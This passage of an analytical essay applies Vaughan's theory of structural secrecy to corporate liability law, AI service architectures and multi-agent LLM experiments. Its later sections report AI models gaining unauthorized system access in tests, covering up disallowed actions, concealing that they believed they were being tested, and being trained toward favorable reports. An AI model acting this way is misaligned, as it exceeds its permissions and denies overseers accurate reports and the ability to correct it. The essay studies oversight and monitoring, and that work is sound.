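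Yet 1,450 companies had at least one of the two problems, and only about 3% of those had both. Someone who read only inquiry reports would think that structural loss and concealment usually occur together, even though they are independent in this example. Real disasters can follow from a single failure, so the effect is probably weaker in practice, but it would still make the two problems look more closely linked than they are.

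Choosing well-documented cases adds another bias. Prosecutors and committees with the power to demand internal messages tend to get involved when they suspect wrongdoing, and the messages they find make a case famous. A company that lost a warning innocently and hurt nobody rarely has to publish its emails. These three cases therefore show that both kinds of failure can occur in one organization, but not how common either is.

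An organization that looks beyond the original disaster may find other problems. In 2014, after the scandal broke, GM reviewed its other safety problems and issued 84 recalls, covering about 30 million vehicles. Some involved other faulty ignition switches. But the scandal had also made GM more willing to recall cars for minor faults, so we can't infer from the number of recalls how many serious warnings it had previously lost.

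A permanent investigator might do better than one ministers appoint after each scandal. In *Public inquiries*, Williams proposes a standing institution to investigate systemic harm. His main aim is to give the people affected a right to the truth, but such a body could also study near misses if it had the power to. Benneyworth similarly wants the NHS to look for risks before patients come to harm, which would produce records of both successful and failed warnings.

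The most useful comparison for Chester would be with hospitals where doctors raised a similar suspicion and managers acted on it at once. Such hospitals would be hard to find, because a suspicion that managers handled well may have left no record except a confidential personnel file.

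## Does the theory excuse the people in charge?

After a disaster, the head of an organization can often truthfully say that nobody told them about the danger. The theory of structural secrecy seems to strengthen that defense by explaining how the organization made it hard for anyone to tell them. If the defense always worked, leaders would become harder to blame as their organizations grew.

### The charge of determinism

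An early reviewer of Vaughan's 1996 book thought it replaced individual moral responsibility with social determinism, the view that people's circumstances determine what they do. The reviewer also thought Vaughan had confused the specific, known risk of launching a defective booster with the general risks of living with technology. In the reviewer's opinion, the book buried the opposition of the two engineers who knew the O-rings best and didn't mention that nobody had told the crew about the danger.

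The point about the crew is a good one, because NASA's managers knew the erosion was happening, even if they may not have understood how serious it was. People who think a problem is minor may see no reason to mention it, but the astronauts had more reason than anyone to want to judge its seriousness for themselves.

Some accounts of Vaughan's view make it sound deterministic. A Newswise press release issued after the Columbia accident reports her as saying that NASA's structure made the Challenger launch an "inevitable mistake". An organization's structure can make a bad decision likely, but "inevitable" is too strong here, because NASA would probably have waited if Lund had stuck to his first recommendation.

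In her 1998 paper, Vaughan writes that "people must be held responsible for action resulting in social harm", and that penalties can make them answer publicly for what they did. But she objects to relying on penalties to prevent further harm. If an organization fires a manager but keeps the same goals, budget and reporting lines, the next person in the job faces the same conditions. NASA's history fits this, since different managers went on to accept foam strikes.

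She also doubts that the threat of punishment does much, because it can't deter people who don't think they are doing anything wrong. One study she cites followed white-collar offenders for 126 months after prison and found that their punishment had not deterred them from offending again. But those people had already broken the law, so the finding may not apply well to managers who believed they were following the rules. Other research she cites found some deterrent effect in some situations.

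Vaughan also holds NASA's top officials, Congress and the White House responsible. She writes that they "set up the tragedy" through political bargains that made routine, economical flights a priority and let civilians fly on the shuttle to promote the agency. She suggests that regulators hold top administrators accountable for their subordinates' actions, even without a "smoking gun", by making the administrators match their goals to their resources.

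However, she also says that the politicians meant no harm and saw their decisions as normal, which is what she says about the managers. If that doesn't excuse Congress, it doesn't excuse Mulloy either. A better reason to hold the politicians responsible is that they had more power over the conditions NASA worked under. Congress could have given NASA more money or accepted fewer flights, but an engineer at Marshall could do neither.

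### From ignorance to excuse

A director who pleads ignorance is relying on an argument like this:

1. People are to blame for failing to prevent a harm only if they knew about the danger or were to blame for not knowing.
2. The director did not know about the danger.
3. The director was not to blame for not knowing.
4. Therefore, the director is not to blame for failing to prevent the harm.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Evidence of structural secrecy supports the second premise but not the third, because someone set up the reporting system and someone had the authority to change it. If that was the director's job, the director may be at fault for not knowing, which philosophers call culpable ignorance.

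Suppose the director of the water company, whose form had room for only one test result, never hears about the high lead reading at the school. If an auditor had warned her about the form and she did nothing, she is to blame for not knowing. If nobody had warned her and the form had caused no trouble in 30 years, blaming her seems harsh. In a case between these two, she ignored the auditor, but a better form would have made no difference because the technician, sure that she had contaminated the sample, would have left out the high reading anyway. The director then neglected her duty, but her neglect did not cause the harm.

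A director may also be unaware that the reporting system is faulty, for the same structural reasons that she is unaware of the lead. One could then ask whether she should have checked the system, and whether she knew that she should have. It seems too lenient to blame her only if she knowingly neglected her duty, because most people who neglect a reporting system never think about it, and so hardly any director would be to blame. We blame a surgeon who forgets to count the sponges before closing a wound, even if the count never crossed the surgeon's mind, because remembering it is part of the job.

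Vaughan's theory weakens the excuse that the people in charge didn't know. If every organization is prone to structural secrecy, an experienced administrator should expect some important facts to go missing, even without knowing which ones, and should look for them.

NASA's leaders before 1986 could say in their defense that they had the Flight Readiness Review, which was supposed to bring problems to light. The stronger complaint against them is that they left their safety offices dependent on the programs those offices checked. Their successors had less of an excuse for never fully fixing this, because the presidential commission had told them to.

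### Many hands

Sometimes there seems to be nobody to blame. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's actions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Vaughan describes something similar in companies, where each employee's act can be legitimate even though the acts together break the law.

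In the chemical plant example, each team checked its own change properly, so it would be unfair to blame either team for the leaking pipe. Perhaps a plant manager should have made someone responsible for checking how changes would work together. But if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the need, people may get hurt without anyone having done wrong.

Thompson preferred to judge each official separately, asking whether that person's action or omission contributed to the result and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. He rejected holding whoever is at the top responsible for everything, which ignores whether that person could have done anything about it. He also rejected holding the whole group responsible, which would treat Boisjoly, who argued against the launch, like the executives who overruled him.

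This approach doesn't require dividing a fixed amount of blame among the people involved. If Reinartz and Mulloy could each have told Aldrich about the O-rings, the fact that both could have spoken up doesn't halve either man's responsibility.

### Can a company know what none of its employees knows?

US courts face the same problem when they have to decide what a company knew. A company is normally criminally liable only if at least one employee committed the whole offense, with the required state of mind, while acting within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, give an example in which nobody is guilty under this rule. One employee certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Another employee knows about a conflict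 but not about the certificate, so the company has made a false statement without either employee lying.

Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a company knows everything that its employees know between them. The best-known case is *United States v. Bank of New England*, decided in 1987 by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by using several checks at once, and the jury convicted the bank of failing 31 times to report the withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the other parts, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this let the jury convict it for having a "poor communications network". The appeals court called the instruction "not only proper but necessary", because large corporations divide up what they know.

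Structural secrecy alone was not enough to convict the bank, because the jury also had to find that it had acted willfully. A witness testified that a head teller had knowingly failed to file a report because the man was "a good customer". Nyquist and colleagues, who work for a law firm that defends companies, think the court relied on the teller's intent rather than on adding up what several people knew. Their reading leaves out the court's statement that the jury could also have found "flagrant indifference" in the staff's failure to ask about the withdrawals, since employees already suspected that the customer was a bookmaker. Ignoring that suspicion would still be worse than innocently failing to put facts together.

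Other courts have limited the doctrine. The D.C. Circuit (2010) did so in a case against SAIC, a contractor that advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material while working for companies involved in such recycling. A jury had found that SAIC knowingly made false claims for payment, after the judge told jurors to treat all the employees' knowledge as one pool. The appeals court threw out that part of the verdict, objecting to building a guilty state of mind from "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by people who might never have met. It upheld the finding that SAIC had broken its contract, because that finding did not depend on what anyone knew.

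If a company can avoid liability whenever knowledge is scattered among its employees, it has a reason to keep those employees apart. But if the law adds up everything employees know, it may demand the impossible of large companies. Ten employees make 45 pairs whose combined knowledge might be dangerous, while 10,000 employees make about 50 million. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis criticizes the law for applying the same doctrine of knowledge to all corporations, although knowledge works differently depending on a company's size and industry.

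The D.C. Circuit's solution seems sensible. A structure that kept a company from learning the truth can be evidence that the company was deliberately ignorant or reckless, but the structure isn't enough by itself.

Courts still accept collective knowledge more readily than collective intent. In 2015 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss charges that the utility PG&E had willfully broken pipeline safety rules, though prosecutors had told the grand jury to consider the actions of all the company's employees. But at the 2016 trial, the judge told the jury it could find willfulness only if a particular employee had acted willfully. In a review published in March 2026, Nyquist and colleagues conclude that courts have yet to use the doctrine to establish criminal intent in a case like that of the false certificate.

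Prosecutors have also become less interested in such cases. In December 2025, Justice Department officials said prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they can also charge an individual. One of the officials, Matthew Galeotti, said the department did not want to hold companies liable for diffuse knowledge. A later administration could reverse this policy.

### Avoiding the facts

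Strategic ignorance is harder to excuse than an honest failure to learn something, and the law treats one form of it, willful blindness, as knowledge. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a defendant is willfully blind only if they believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

In that case, Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a French company's deep fryer, using a model from outside the United States that had no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its version infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it was a copy. He missed the French company's patent and cleared the fryer for sale. Like NASA's reviewers, the lawyer depended on what the people under review told him, but the Court held that a jury could find that Pentalpha had deliberately withheld the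 information from him.

The Court distinguished willful blindness from recklessness and negligence. Applied to the water company's director, the differences are roughly these:

| State of mind | What the director does |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | She knows that the school's water has too much lead. |
| Willful blindness | She thinks it very likely does, and tells her staff not to send her the results. |
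| Recklessness | She knows there is a substantial, unjustified risk, and carries on anyway. |
| Negligence | She doesn't know about the risk, but should. |
| No fault | She doesn't know about the risk, and has no reason to. |

A director who honestly doesn't know of the danger because of structural secrecy belongs in one of the last two rows. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the ruling could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. But the ruling would not apply to a director who had merely failed to fix a bad form.

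### The duty to have a reporting system

Corporate law comes closer to punishing that failure. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, a court in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, said directors must try in good faith to make sure their company has an adequate system for getting information to them. A director who does not try may be personally liable. The court also said this was possibly the hardest theory in corporate law for a plaintiff to win on.

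In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim go ahead in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. The shareholder who sued alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular schedule for discussing food safety, and that managers had received worrying reports while the board heard only favorable news. The directors pointed to the company's safety manuals, audits and government inspections. The court answered that none of these showed the board itself had a system for monitoring food safety. At that stage the court had to draw reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favor, so it did not decide whether the directors were liable.

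The duty is to try, so even a poor reporting system can satisfy it. In 2015 a Delaware court dismissed a similar suit over deaths at General Motors because GM had a system for reporting risks to its board, even if the shareholders thought it should have had a better one. This standard leaves out much of what Vaughan describes, because structural secrecy can persist in organizations with elaborate reporting systems. If the same test had applied to NASA, which is not a Delaware corporation, the Flight Readiness Review would probably have protected its leaders.

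Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* reports that in 2021 a Delaware court allowed shareholders' claims about the 737 MAX to proceed against Boeing's directors but dismissed the claims against its officers. (In 2023 the same court held, in a case about McDonald's, that officers also have a duty of oversight.) The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, so no trial established what the directors had known. Because the shareholders had sued on Boeing's behalf, the settlement compensated the company and not the families of those killed in the crashes.

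Vaughan favors a more direct approach from Christopher Stone's 1975 book *Where the Law Ends*. When regulators settle a case, they could require the company to repair what Stone called its "information net". They might set standards for handling information, protect whistleblowers and install government inspectors. Unlike firing someone, these measures would change the conditions for whoever takes the job next. Detailed reporting rules could also give managers more paperwork than they can absorb, as Vaughan warns. On-site inspectors might avoid some of that problem because they could look at the work itself.

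## Would specialized AI services have structural secrecy built in?

NASA, General Motors and the Countess of Chester Hospital were organizations of people, but engineers can build something similar out of software. Each part gets a task and some information, and passes its results to the next part. Replacing the workers with AI may not eliminate structural secrecy, because the work would still be divided.

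### Drexler's proposal

Writers on advanced AI had often assumed a single agent with general abilities, pursuing its own goals. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that equally broad abilities could come from many AI services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could grow to cover almost any task people wanted. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services".

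Part of Drexler's evidence was that companies can do things no individual could, because they divide the work among specialists. He wrote that managing several specialties has "only limited overlap" with the core knowledge of each one. Drexler treats this as a reason why dividing the work is efficient, but Vaughan would see it as a reason why managers miss dangers.

Drexler also treated limits on information as a safety measure. Developers can control what data a service receives in training and in use. A service can't act on a fact that it never received and can't infer, and it can't pass that fact to other services, even in a coded message. He also argued that training a service to do its task efficiently should remove abilities the task doesn't need, leaving no spare capacity for plans such as world domination.

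Specialized AI services would also have no spare time to notice one another's problems. A service that receives only what its task requires can't overhear things the way colleagues in an office do.

Four years later, Drexler thought his abstract model still fit AI development quite well, although large language models had taken the technology far from anything he had expected. Developers can now make several services out of one general-purpose model by giving each copy different instructions and data.

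### Losing knowledge by design

The worry is that such a system would reproduce the conditions Vaughan described. The services divide the work, and each receives only what its interface (the agreed form of its inputs and outputs) passes to it. Whoever coordinates them gets their results but not the work behind them, and the overseer judges the whole system from what the services report.

Suppose a grocery company delivers fresh fish, which it considers unsafe after two hours out of refrigeration. Four AI services direct the receiving, picking, loading and driving. Each may leave the fish unrefrigerated for up to 30 minutes, so the total can't exceed two hours. Later the company adds a fifth service, which repacks orders into smaller boxes and has the same limit. One day, every service takes 25 minutes. All five correctly report "within limit", but a customer gets fish that has been out for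 125 minutes.

The overseer can't detect this from the reports, because five reports of "within limit" are consistent with any total from 0 to 150 minutes. Each service recorded its number of minutes, but the interface passed on only whether that number was within the limit.

Testing might not reveal the danger either. Suppose each service is equally likely to take any time from 0 to 30 minutes, independently of the others. The total exceeds 120 minutes only if the five unused times add up to less than 30, and the chance of that is

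1/5! = 1/120

A company making 12,000 deliveries a month would send out about 100 unsafe boxes. Yet a trial of 50 deliveries would have about a two-in-three chance of finding none, and tests of one service at a time would never find any.

The company could fix this by cutting every limit to 24 minutes. Passing along a running total would be more efficient, because the driver could then hurry when the packers had been slow.

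A careful designer would have multiplied five by 30 and seen the problem. That is easy when one company sets all the limits and measures them in minutes, but harder when the services come from different suppliers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may arise from how several suppliers' technologies interact, and so appear only when a customer starts using the AI. Suppliers may also keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons.

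Drexler recognized that stable components could behave unexpectedly when combined. He thought developers could learn to avoid designs that caused this, perhaps with AI's help, and that doing so would be easier than confining a single agent able to modify itself. He also suggested monitoring which services a system uses. For example, a warning might go off if a system for organizing food production started using services for making neurotoxins. But the fish company uses only ordinary delivery services, so this monitoring would not flag it.

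A single general agent wouldn't necessarily be better. Drexler argues that giving a complex task to one opaque system reproduces the task's divisions inside that system, where nobody can see them. One large model that ran the whole fish delivery might also fail to add up the minutes, and it would have no interfaces where someone could check. This is a good reason to prefer services, as long as somebody checks the interfaces.

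### Which conditions carry over?

Some of the conditions that cause structural secrecy in a firm would be just as strong among AI services, while others would be weaker or take a different form.

| Condition | In a firm | Among AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Divided work | Each unit sees mainly its own part | Each service may see nothing but its own part |
| Specialized language | Units develop separate vocabularies | Services can share one model and one language |
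| Summaries | Managers can't read everything, and some details are never written down | Software can record every message, but people still can't read them all |
| Information dependence | Reviewers rely on the people they review | Reviewers can test a copy of a service, if they have access to it |
| Motives | People may want promotion or fear dismissal | Services have no careers, but training can reward favorable reports |

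Being able to test copies of a service is an advantage. NASA's reviewers couldn't run the booster group's analysis a thousand times with different inputs to see when it went wrong. Drexler lists separate testing of components among the benefits of his approach. But the fish example shows that a service can pass all its own tests and still contribute to a danger.

### One model and one language

In the economists' model of specialized vocabularies, units need separate codes partly because people can learn only so many words. A large language model has learned the vocabularies of many professions, so services built on it have less need for private codes. They can still misunderstand a shared term. For example, "delivery time" might mean minutes spent driving in one service's instructions and minutes since leaving the warehouse in another's.

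Sharing a model can also lead services to make the same mistakes. Suppose the fish company's five services all use one model, which takes more of the allowed time on busy days. In the extreme case, all five always take equally long, so the total exceeds two hours whenever each takes more than 24 minutes. That happens in one delivery in five instead of one in 120.

The same problem affects reviewers. A reviewer built on the same model as the service it checks may miss the same things, much as a second reporting chain might if its members had the same training as the first. Drexler considered diversity among AI systems essential for independent checks. The company could buy its reviewer from a different developer, but might then lose some of the benefit of a common language.

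### Records of everything

Software can save every message that one AI service sends another, so investigators could read the transcript instead of relying on testimony, as they had to when reconstructing Thiokol's half hour on mute.

A complete log also makes up for what summaries leave out, since anyone who has it can look up the fish's five times and add them. But someone still has to think of asking for the total.

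People also can't read that much text. In one experiment, AI agents carried out 474 small writing projects for $149 and processed about 222 million tokens, the word fragments that language models handle. About 83% of this was text reused from a cache. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read the remaining 40 million tokens. An AI could read the log instead, but the overseer would then depend on that AI's report. This is still better than depending on a summary alone, because the overseer can check parts of the report against the log.

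A log of messages may also leave out much of what a model did to reach its answer. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

An Anthropic tool turns a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another model's internal state in words, and a third to reconstruct the state from the description. A poor reconstruction shows that the description left something out, a check that few summaries in human organizations have.

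The researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. An overseer who read only the model's messages would have missed this. But the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. Lindsey considers tools that translate internal activity into text useful, but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

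### Reports without careers

An AI service has no salary or promotion to protect by hiding bad news, but training can still bias its reports toward good news. Developers often train models by rewarding the outputs that raters prefer. If raters give higher marks to reports of success, training will make such reports more common, even when the work has failed. Tullock described a similar selection in government, where supervisors promoted flatterers, although selection through training doesn't require the service to want anything.

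Drexler saw this danger and warned in one of his headings that competitive pressures may favor AI systems that produce "perversely appealing messages". Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding a service for how well its reports match the log instead of how good they sound. That works for a report of how many minutes something was out of the refrigerator, but it is harder for a report on whether a design is safe, because the rater may not know the answer.

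A model given a narrow task can still act outside it. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. They were also general-purpose, whereas Drexler hoped for services that lacked the abilities and information to do much beyond their tasks.

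Lindsey mentions cases in which AI systems tried to cover up disallowed actions. Structural secrecy doesn't explain these cases, because the information was not just lost between two interfaces. An overseer of AI services would therefore have to consider something like deliberate suppression as well as accidental loss, as investigators of human organizations do.

### Withholding information on purpose

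Drexler's limits on information are a form of compartmentalization. The fish company might give its route planner the customers' addresses but not their card numbers. If an attacker took over the planner, the card numbers would be safe. The planner doesn't need them, so withholding them has almost no downside.

Other restrictions do more harm. Suppose the company stops telling the route planner how long each earlier step took, because the times show how fast individual packers work. Protecting the packers' privacy is a legitimate aim, but the company also unintentionally keeps the planner from learning that a box of fish has already been out for 100 minutes, so the planner schedules a 25-minute drive.

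Somebody knows about a deliberate restriction and can weigh its drawbacks, so it is easier to correct than an accidental one, which may go unnoticed. The company could, for example, pass on the total time without saying who took how long. However, people can forget why they chose a restriction, or add a service later without asking whether the restriction still makes sense.

It also matters who the restriction applies to. The route planner can be ignorant of most things while the overseer has access to everything. Compartmentalization becomes structural secrecy when the overseer sees only what each compartment passes on. NASA's safety offices were in that position because they couldn't run their own tests. An overseer of AI services would need access to the services' logs and to copies of the services, and enough time and skill to use them.

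People outside an AI company who want to judge its systems also depend on the company for information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how well the company oversees its AI agents. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. This would reduce the dependence more than published figures would, because the evaluators could look for problems that Anthropic had not thought to measure. But this is only a plan, and Anthropic would still decide who gets access.

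### An organization made of language models

In *Artificial Organisations* (2026), William Waites of the University of Southampton describes a working system that uses compartmentalization to catch mistakes. He argues that human institutions don't assume everyone in them is reliable. They divide duties and have people check one another's work, and he thinks designers of AI systems should do the same.

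His system writes short documents. An agent called the Composer writes a draft from a set of sources. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and sends it back if any claim lacks support. The Critic then scores the draft from 0 to 100 without seeing the sources. A reviewer who has read them might fill gaps in the argument from memory and not notice that other readers can't follow it. Human peer reviewers can break the rules on anonymity, but the Critic has no software function for retrieving the sources. If its score is below the acceptance threshold, typically 85, the Composer tries again.

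The system completed 327 of 474 projects, at an average cost of 29 cents. The Corroborator checked 733 documents and flagged 52% as containing unsupported claims. In the 98 projects with a full set of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points, or 79%, between the first draft and the last.

In one project, the Composer had to summarize the themes of a body of research but received only a list of search results. It made up themes, and the Corroborator rejected them. On its second attempt, the Composer pointed out the mismatch but produced nothing useful. Its third attempt was an accurate bibliography, which the Critic scored at 28 because it wasn't the requested summary. On its fourth, the Composer refused to invent a summary and offered four alternatives, and this response scored 85. Nobody had told the Composer to refuse, but Waites notes that the Composer had access to theories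 about institutional design while it worked, which may have influenced its answer.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Waites takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as a sign of quality control, but flipping a coin would also produce an even split. Finding out whether the Corroborator judged documents well would require comparing its verdicts with those of human experts.

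The rising scores have a similar problem, because the system kept revising until a score was high enough. Suppose the Critic had picked whole numbers from 1 to 100 at random. The average first score would be 50.5, and the average final score, which had to be at least 85, would be 92.5. Scores would rise by 42 points on average even if the writing never changed. The real Critic was surely less random, and some of the improvement is probably real, but we can't tell how much from the scores.

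Waites acknowledges that the study had no comparison group and used only one family of models. The system also wrote the paper about itself, under his direction. He proposes comparing it with a single agent doing every job, and with a version in which the Critic is merely told not to look at the sources. Experiments like these are one of the best reasons to study AI organizations. Researchers couldn't run NASA twice with a different safety office, but they can give two versions of an AI system the same task and change one channel.

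The system also has some of the weaknesses it was meant to avoid. When the Composer described the system itself, the Corroborator rejected six drafts in a row. Some of these rejections were examples of information dependence, because the documents the Corroborator had didn't mention features that existed. The Corroborator would presumably also approve a false claim that the Composer had copied accurately from a bad source. When the record of a project gets too long for the model to handle, another agent, the Compressor, replaces it with a summary and discards the exact words. Waites has published the full histories, so an investigator may be able to see details that the agents had lost.

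### Who feels responsible for one part?

People also build AI systems in parts. Since the 1970s, software engineers have practiced information hiding, in which each module hides its inner workings from the others. A developer can then change one module without understanding the rest. Engineers value this because it can make software easier to repair, although studies of its benefits have had mixed results.

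Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who developed AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm but thought preventing it was somebody else's job, usually at an earlier or later stage. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses the pipe for gun barrels. Another, who built translation demonstrations, thought the client who put the service into use was ultimately responsible.

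People closer to the final product saw possible harms more clearly, but they didn't always want to know more. A technical lead at a company that made virtual reality software for defense clients was glad that program managers dealt with the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Most of this isn't structural secrecy, because the developers knew that harm was possible. Modular work had weakened their sense that they should do something about it. The technical lead's relief is closer to strategic ignorance. But the interviews also include a clear example of structural loss. At one company, software engineers often filled out the ethics assessments, while a researcher who talked to customers said that filling them out wasn't his role. He thought someone with his knowledge might have had more to contribute.

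Widder and Nafus's interviews suggest that the developers' roles mattered more than their characters. Some who, as engineers, saw no connection between their work and its harms found the connection much harder to deny when friends or relatives asked what they did for a living. The interviews don't show that modular development leads to more harmful products, since Widder and Nafus did not compare it with any other kind.

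Poor records make it easier to avoid responsibility. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which AI suppliers can blame one another because few keep records good enough to trace a failure. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that sharing responsibility inside one organization can have the same effect.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends that the organization using an AI system remain primarily responsible, while its suppliers answer for what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Under this rule, the grocery company would bear most of the blame for the fish, since it added the fifth service and was best placed to add up the minutes. But if suppliers were responsible only for what they knew, they would have a reason not to ask how customers used their services. The rule would work better if it also covered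 what they could easily have found out.

One engineer whom Widder and Nafus interviewed did look beyond her own task. A client wanted her team to build what it called "object tracking" and supplied videos for training the system. When she watched them, she saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night, and she realized that the software would report people on a break as doing nothing. Her team gave the project low priority until the client lost interest, so they never built the system. But if the client took the job to another developer, what she had learned would not have been passed on.

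## Do teams of AI agents lose knowledge between them?

Researchers can test whether a team of AI agents fails because its knowledge is divided. They give one agent all the facts about a problem and check that it finds the right answer. Then they divide the same facts among several copies of the same model and let the copies talk. If the lone agent succeeds and the group fails, the model was capable enough, and dividing the knowledge probably caused the failure. This result is the clearest sign of structural secrecy in a team of agents. Nobody could run a similar experiment at NASA and Thiokol, giving one engineer everything people there knew about the O-rings to see whether that engineer would have stopped the launch.

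A team of agents can fail in three ways. A crucial fact may never come up, so it is lost. It may come up without the other agents understanding it or giving it any weight. Or the agents may have every fact and still reason badly, in which case a single agent would probably have failed too. Many studies of agent teams don't separate these failures, so they are weak evidence about structural secrecy.

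### One agent with all the facts

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the hidden-profile experiments on human groups into a test called HiddenBench. In one of its 65 tasks, four agents choose among three places to go in an emergency. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

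- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A huge fire is blocking the supply truck.

Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. The river and the dam are alarming only in combination, like the new pressure and the new seal in the chemical plant example. The researchers did not tell the agents that they had different information.

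GPT-4.1, a language model, wrote most of the tasks. From its 200 candidates, Li and colleagues kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents got right at least 80% of the time with all the facts, but at most 20% of the time with only their own share. This selection guaranteed a gap in accuracy before the agents spoke, but discussion could still have closed it.

Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.1% for groups of agents after discussion. Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to human groups.

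| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 39% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 1% | 23% | 73% |

Talking closed about 54% of the gap for the people and 31% for the agents. The agents reasoned better than the people when they had all the information, but they were worse at pooling what each of them knew.

The lone agents didn't have to take part in a discussion, so some of the damage may come from the discussion itself rather than from dividing the facts. A better control would have been a group in which every agent had all the facts, like the fully informed groups in Stasser and Titus's experiment.

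### Do stronger models do better?

Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. Google's Gemini models did best. Groups of GPT-5 agents were not much better than groups of the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, and groups of GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from talking.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar test on newer models. Groups of four Claude agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates, in 400 trials per model.

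| Model | One agent with all the facts | Groups with divided facts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models (Li and colleagues) | 81% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Li and colleagues) | 98% | 67% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Near 100% | About 85% |
| Other Claude models (Anthropic) | Near 100% | 17–36% |

Most of the Claude groups picked the right option less than half the time, which is worse than chance, because their shared facts had misled them.

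Anthropic concludes that groups do better as models become more capable, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. However, the two tests used different tasks and models, and much of the improvement Anthropic found came from a single model. Mythos 5 groups did much better than groups of other models with the facts divided in the same way, so structure alone does not make the loss unavoidable. But Mythos 5 groups still went wrong in about 15% of trials that a single Mythos 5 agent would nearly always have got right.

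### Unsaid or unheard?

Li and colleagues tested two changes to the discussion on 18 of the tasks to find out whether the agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them. In one version, software attached all of each agent's information to its first message. In the other, an extra agent acted as a secretary and summarized in each round what the others had disclosed so far.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
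|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| With a secretary | 24% | 71% |
| With everything disclosed at once | 93% | 98% |

When all the facts were disclosed, both models were nearly always right. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents fail because they don't bring facts up, not because they reason badly about them. That fits GPT-4.1 but fits Gemini 2.5 Flash less well, because the secretary raised its accuracy by 54 points even though a secretary can only repeat what someone has already said. Perhaps many of the facts had come up but the other agents had not taken them in. Or the agents may have seen from the summaries what was still missing and shared more.

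The people in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's study usually chose wrongly even after learning every fact, but they had already formed a preference from partial information. The software disclosed the agents' facts before discussion began, so the experiment does not show that agents would change their minds if a fact came up late. In Anthropic's test, agents sometimes mentioned a decisive fact but did not press it once the others had agreed.

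On the three tasks also given to people, GPT-4.1 groups scored 23% in ordinary discussion, 37% when the researchers told them that their information differed, and 47% when told to share everything. Longer discussions did not help. Accuracy was 23% after 15 rounds but 13% after 20, possibly because the extra discussion strengthened a wrong consensus.

A short procedure did much better. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Then each summarized the best evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. On the 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 4% to 80% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The procedure is similar to adding a required line for doubts to a report, and it worked even though nobody told the agents that their facts differed. These gains may be unusually large, though. In ordinary discussion, Gemini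 2.5 Flash scored 55% on the whole benchmark but only 17% on these 18 tasks, so either the tasks were much harder than average or the setup was different.

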